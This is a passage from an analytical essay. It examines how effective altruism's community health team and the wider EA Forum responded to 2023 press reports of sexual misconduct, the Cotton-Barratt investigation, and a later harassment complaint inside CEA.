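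Several people warned against treating the two articles as separate evidence. One commenter said some of the allegations overlapped, though many of Bloomberg's were new. Jason didn't know how many of the stories involved the same men, so he couldn't estimate the true number of cases. Some women spoke to both magazines, so adding up the sources in each article would count those women twice, and the number of accused men could be smaller than the number of sources. If a few men were responsible for many of the incidents, readers could learn less from the articles about the average man in these communities and more about how long people let the worst ones carry on.

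### The votes on Gopalakrishnan's post

Bloomberg reported that Gopalakrishnan's EA Forum post about her experiences "was strongly downvoted, and she eventually removed it". A commenter called this "misleading at best", noting that the post's score was +24 on 12 November 2022 and +61 two days later. The commenter still found the article's main argument plausible.

A Forum score is upvotes minus downvotes, with some users' votes counting for more than others'. A post can score +61 despite a good deal of hostility, since 161 points of upvotes and 100 of downvotes give the same score as 70 and 9. But upvotes clearly outweighed downvotes on both dates, and the score was rising. Unless it collapsed later, Bloomberg's sentence would have misled most readers.

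Huet seems to have been wrong about the votes, but the hostility she was trying to convey was real. The scores don't measure how the replies felt to Gopalakrishnan, because people can upvote a post without writing anything, while its author has to read every hostile comment under it. A self-described outsider called the post "heavily downvoted" but was mainly upset by the comments, including the one that called the post bigoted. This person thought commenters kept blaming Gopalakrishnan even after she said the comments distressed her.

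### Complaints about tone

A commenter replying to the outsider corrected the point about votes, but began by saying that women often want emotional support when men try to solve their problems. Intentionally or not, the commenter treated a complaint about how people had behaved as a difference between the sexes.

titotal thought that people should both correct the press and try to reduce misconduct, but that anyone who mentioned only the first gave the impression that the second didn't matter. A user called Morgan made the same sort of objection to "humans are gonna human", which struck Morgan as trivialising. fenneko replied that you can believe New York has too many murders and should do more to prevent them, while also believing that it's no more dangerous than other American cities. Morgan asked fenneko to imagine a victim of sexual assault reading that at the top of the thread. Mazzola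 answered that she was one, that she thought the comment was great, and that Morgan was patronising women by assuming they couldn't follow it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned the credibility of one of Huet's sources. He wrote that, if he remembered correctly, the source had invented a story about his private life and kept repeating it to journalists, so people should disregard her other allegations unless independent witnesses supported them. He offered his own denial as evidence and was unsure whether she had started the story. Even if he was right, his objection applied to only one of eight women.

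The moderators intervened in a different exchange. An account called Eugenics-Adjacent had predicted that "the devoted EA crowd" would rationalise the stories, downvote them and bury them under new posts. Mazzola took the username as an insult to the whole movement and called it "monstrously illmannered". Lorenzo Buonanno, a moderator, told her that her comment was needlessly unkind and assumed bad faith, since the name might have been sarcastic. Another user thought the name looked like a deliberate insult, and pointed out that the account had opened by accusing effective altruists of bad faith. Mazzola apologised and struck through her harshest phrases. Buonanno added that threads like this tend to escalate as each side comes to see the other as hostile, unless people actively try to be kind.

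## What the community health team said and did

CEA's community health team was the closest thing effective altruism had to an authority for handling misconduct. People could report problems to it, openly or anonymously. The team could advise them, talk to the person they had complained about, and keep that person out of CEA's events. It also talked to people who were deciding whether to work with someone. It had no power over who lived in a group house, whom an AI company employed, or how a rationalist organisation such as CFAR handled complaints. If someone thought a crime might have occurred, the team encouraged them to consider all their options, including legal advice.

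### Replies to Time and Bloomberg

Catherine Low, a member of the team, replied to Time's report in the EA Forum thread about it. She said what the team had known about each case in the article.

After Gopalakrishnan's post in November 2022, the team had asked whether she wanted to tell it more about the incidents. The team wasn't sure who the man at Joseph's dinner was, but thought he might be someone CEA had banned from its events almost five years earlier. Time had reported a second woman's allegation against the man, and it resembled a public accusation against the person CEA had banned. The team had been in touch with that woman, but had only recently heard about the dinner. So if he was the same man, CEA had banned him for reasons other than what Joseph described.

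About a year before the article, the team had heard about the man who helped run the San Francisco house. It had barred him from future CEA events and offered to help the woman who accused him. But he had attended an EA Global conference about five years earlier, so the ban probably made little difference to his life or to the women he lived with. The team hadn't known about the document in which the residents debated what to do. It also didn't recognise Time's accounts of men who had drawn students into polyamorous relationships.

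These answers support what commenters said about the iceberg effect, since even the people whose job was to receive reports learned of some cases from a magazine.

Gopalakrishnan then asked about a volunteer mediator who, she had heard, handled sexual assault cases for CFAR. Some women had told her that they faced retaliation if they talked about a case after the mediator had ruled on it. Low replied that she knew nothing about CFAR's processes and suggested contacting CFAR. Another commenter didn't think this was enough. They said that CEA must know a good deal about CFAR, some of it not public, and asked what the team would tell someone considering a CFAR workshop. The question was reasonable, because the team could warn people about an organisation even if it couldn't tell that organisation what to do.

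When Bloomberg's article came out a month later, one commenter hoped that the team would respond as it had to Time. Low commented in the thread, but only to explain which inquiries were under way. She didn't go through Huet's cases, and the team doesn't seem to have made a separate statement about the article. The team may have felt that it had little to add, as it had already discussed some of the cases and many of the others concerned rationalists.

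Low said three inquiries were under way. She and two colleagues were studying the experiences of women and gender minorities in EA. An outside law firm was investigating Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former board member of CEA's parent organisation, and how the team had handled complaints about him. The team was also reviewing its handling of that case and its procedures in general.

None of this work began because of Bloomberg. Low, Anubhuti Oak and Łukasz Grabowski (2023) had announced the study on 14 February, in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people*, and traced it to December 2022, before Time's report. Low wrote that she had been "frustrated and angered" by what some women had experienced, from being vastly outnumbered at a meeting to sexual harassment "and much worse".

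### Angela Pang's case

Angela Pang, one of the women in Huet's article, wrote in the Bloomberg thread that Julia Wise of CEA's community health team had handled her report of an assault "extremely respectfully". Time had described Wise as CEA's longest-serving employee.

Wise had wanted to ban the man, but Pang had hoped for more options and thought there wasn't enough support to reach a solution that satisfied her. By the time Pang commented, more reports had come in and he was no longer welcome at CEA's events. She considered most of EA respectful and aimed her complaint "much, much more" at rationalist culture. She said a lack of moderation there emboldened men whom insiders already knew to avoid.

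Pang added that she would have reported everything far sooner if there had been more options for victims, or if the line between EA and the rationalist community had been clearer. She and Wise were discussing how to encourage people to report problems earlier.

Her comment is good evidence that the team could treat someone well, but it also shows why a ban can be a poor remedy. If a woman's main concern is that a man has taken back his admission, or that her friends still invite him to dinner, keeping him out of a conference doesn't help much. She may even have a reason not to report him if she doesn't want a ban and that is the only likely result.

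### Who should investigate

Many readers already had reason to doubt the team, because Wise had known about complaints against Cotton-Barratt while he was still on the board of Effective Ventures UK (EV UK), the British half of CEA's parent organisation. Cotton-Barratt had resigned from the board on 11 February 2023 after reports of sexual misconduct, and EV UK announced that he had also given up his role at Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. His account differed from Time's in "scope and emphasis", but he accepted that he had made significant mistakes and said he also regretted his behaviour in other cases.

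Cotton-Barratt's influence went beyond the board. The team said in a comment that he had worked on CEA projects since at least 2017 and taken part in important conversations about its leadership. So the team had been dealing with complaints about a man who had a say in how its own employer was run. Even fenneko, who thought the press had been unfair to EA, wrote that the case had left them more confident in Open Philanthropy's handling of reports than in CEA's.

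Against this background, Jason and Ivy Mazzola had a long exchange in the Bloomberg thread about who should find out how common misconduct was.

Jason wanted professional investigators from outside EA. He said he didn't put much weight on any organisation's research into itself when it had an incentive to make itself look good, including research by churches and sports leagues. When allegations of sexual misconduct came out of Antarctic research stations, the agencies in charge had hired an independent firm to run surveys and interviews. Jason also described how a group of churches he belonged to responded when one of them discovered a sexual predator. Everyone in the group received contact details for an outside firm, which promised not to pass on anyone's identity without permission. The churches committed in advance to publishing the firm's report, with redactions only to protect survivors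 and witnesses.

He thought outsiders would get better answers as well as more trust. People who had left EA might talk to a stranger but not to CEA. If they named the men in confidence, the firm could also avoid counting the same man twice and apply one definition of who was in EA. For example, twelve women might report misconduct by men they consider effective altruists. If five of them mean the same man, and two of the others mean men who only went to parties, the twelve reports concern six men in EA. Nobody could work that out from an anonymous survey that didn't ask for names.

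Mazzola agreed that an outside firm made sense for an acute crisis like the one at Jason's church. But she wanted CEA to keep collecting data for years, and thought it would be risky for another company to hold that data permanently. She also doubted that people who didn't know the community would ask the right questions, because a survey had to offer suitable choices for misconduct at work, at a party, at a conference or on a course.

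As a compromise, she preferred Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation that wasn't part of EV and had experienced survey staff. She wondered whether EA's members and institutions could ever trust each other if people didn't trust even Rethink Priorities. Jason replied that moving the work there from CEA would barely improve its credibility with the public.

Mazzola was right that someone with inside knowledge should help write the questions, but that isn't a reason for insiders to hold the answers. Jason pointed out that any competent firm would consult the community first, and suggested that an outside organisation could at least guard the data, remove identifying details and check the analysis. That would have kept most of what Mazzola wanted. It would have cost more, and Jason had said that good research wouldn't be quick or cheap.

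Low clarified in a comment that Rethink Priorities had given the team some unpublished data from a 2022 survey, and that the two organisations had discussed collecting more but hadn't decided anything. She corrected Mazzola's impression that CEA would pass its conference surveys and case records to Rethink Priorities.

### The study nobody published

The study went ahead, but the team never published the findings. When a user called Yarrow asked what had happened to it, the team replied that it had looked at existing data, interviewed community members, and read research on women and non-binary people in other communities. It said it had written a long internal document and sent recommendations to various EA organisations and groups. The team apologised and said it hadn't released a public version "for some bureaucratic reasons".

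The reply didn't mention a new survey, so the team probably relied on interviews and the data it already had. The study has no published figures on how many women in EA had experienced harassment, how often, or from whom. The recommendations may have helped, but people outside the organisations that received them can't tell what they were or whether anyone followed them.

Other work on women in EA doesn't measure how often misconduct happened either. *Bridging EA's Gender Gap*, for example, collected input from 60 people, who suggested training for people who run discussions, more awareness that men were hitting on women in professional settings, and a rule that women could ask men out but men couldn't ask women.

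Mazzola had asked people to wait for better data before drawing conclusions about EA. That was sensible advice in March 2023, but CEA did not publish the data she was waiting for. Jason had wanted whoever paid for the research to commit to publishing it before it began, and CEA's failure to publish this study is a good argument for that condition. CEA could have made the same commitment about its own work without hiring an outside firm.

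### The findings on Cotton-Barratt and the team

For its investigation, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, her manager Nicole Ross and several women, and read messages from the time. In early 2024 EV's British and American boards published their conclusions from the investigation, but not the firm's report.

The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them had been upset by it. Some of the women could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying at his house. The boards also found that at least once he kept trying to contact someone after being asked to stop. He said this finding confused him. Some of the incidents happened after Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate.

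The Effective Ventures boards called Cotton-Barratt's behavior sexual misconduct and said he should have foreseen at least part of the harm. They banned him from Effective Ventures' activities for two years from the date of his resignation and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning. He would also need the boards' permission to attend overnight events after the ban ended. Cotton-Barratt called the overall picture "broadly accurate" and said his actions had been "wrong and harmful".

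The boards decided that the team had made important but unintentional mistakes. It had handled some reports about Cotton-Barratt reasonably and others badly. Wise was his friend, and no rule required her to pass the case to someone else, though the boards had no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her. Ross knew only part of the story, and the rest of the team knew nothing until Time's report. The boards also thought the team should have tried harder to learn more from at least one of the women. They considered firing or suspending staff but decided the mistakes weren't serious enough.

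Wise didn't alert the full boards until after Time had described Cotton-Barratt without naming him. She had told one board member, Toby Ord, about some of the behaviour, but only because he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. She later wrote that she hadn't properly thought through Cotton-Barratt's position on the board.

These findings are more reliable than the team's own account would have been, since outside lawyers did the interviews and the boards criticised their own organisation. But the lawyers spoke to women whom Wise already knew about, so the investigation was a poor way to find anyone who had never reported Cotton-Barratt. The boards had also served alongside him or overseen the team. Only the boards and their legal staff saw the full report, a restriction the boards said was necessary to protect the women's anonymity. They advised readers to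 change their minds less than if they could see all the evidence.

Under EV's post, a commenter called Jonas, who had worked with Cotton-Barratt, argued that Cotton-Barratt had failed to understand other people's feelings and wasn't a manipulative predator. Another commenter replied that a skilled manipulator who charmed men and harassed women would get the same praise from a male colleague. She said her own good experiences with Cotton-Barratt didn't prove much either. Someone else thought a colleague's opinion still counted for something. It is some evidence, but weak evidence here, because the boards had found that he behaved this way towards women with less influence than he had, and a male colleague would see little of that.

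### What the team changed

The boards told the team to write formal policies on conflicts of interest and on when to take a case to someone more senior, and EV's lawyers had to approve them. EV also began checking with the team before appointing new board members.

The team changed its daily work in response to its own review. Wise wrote that she should have asked the women whether she could consult a colleague or hand the case over. She also regretted not contacting a woman whom Cotton-Barratt believed he had made uncomfortable. By 2024 the team had more staff, so members could more easily pass on a case that involved a friend. In one recent difficult case, two people went through the information separately and wrote down their proposals before comparing them. Each month the team checked whether it was following its new practices. It was also developing a way to get independent opinions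 on complaints about EV's leaders or anyone else with power over the team.

One commenter welcomed these changes but asked what would have helped the team notice the problem before it became so damaging. Wise answered that advice from other caseworkers had been useful in many situations. This is plausible, because a colleague who wasn't Cotton-Barratt's friend might well have asked why he was still on the board. But the team didn't publish figures on how many cases it had handled under the new system or how the people who reported them felt about it. EV was also about to separate from its projects, and its boards' decisions would bind CEA only while CEA remained part of EV.

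### A complaint inside CEA

A later case involved CEA's own staff. Fran (2026), in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, described what happened after someone raped her in 2024, in an incident unrelated to her work. That November, a colleague sent five people at CEA, including the chief executive and human resources, a document containing a sexualised account of the rape and speculation about her mental health. At least 11 people eventually had access to it, in an organisation of about 50.

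Fran found out only because one recipient told her privately and begged her not to tell HR. She contacted the community health team. As she understood it, the team tried to step in, but CEA told it not to get involved in an HR matter. She heard nothing more for months, and in August 2025 she made a formal complaint.

CEA's outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment. CEA told the two of them to avoid contact but left them working in the same office, and Fran resigned. She appealed to CEA's board, and a second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and ignored it.

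CEA's chief executive apologised publicly and said the organisation had focused too narrowly on the colleague's complaints in the document. Fran found this hard to accept, because the colleague had sent it to people outside HR from the start. By the time the appeal ended, he had left, and CEA had hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a new policy on personal and professional relationships. Fran welcomed the new manager but doubted the policy would help, since CEA had already revised its rules after the Cotton-Barratt case.

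If Fran's understanding is right, the team was willing to act in this case, but its employer, CEA, stopped it. EV's boards had found a different problem in the Cotton-Barratt case, where too much had depended on one person's judgment. Second opinions and monthly checks can improve the team's decisions, but they don't give it the authority to overrule CEA.
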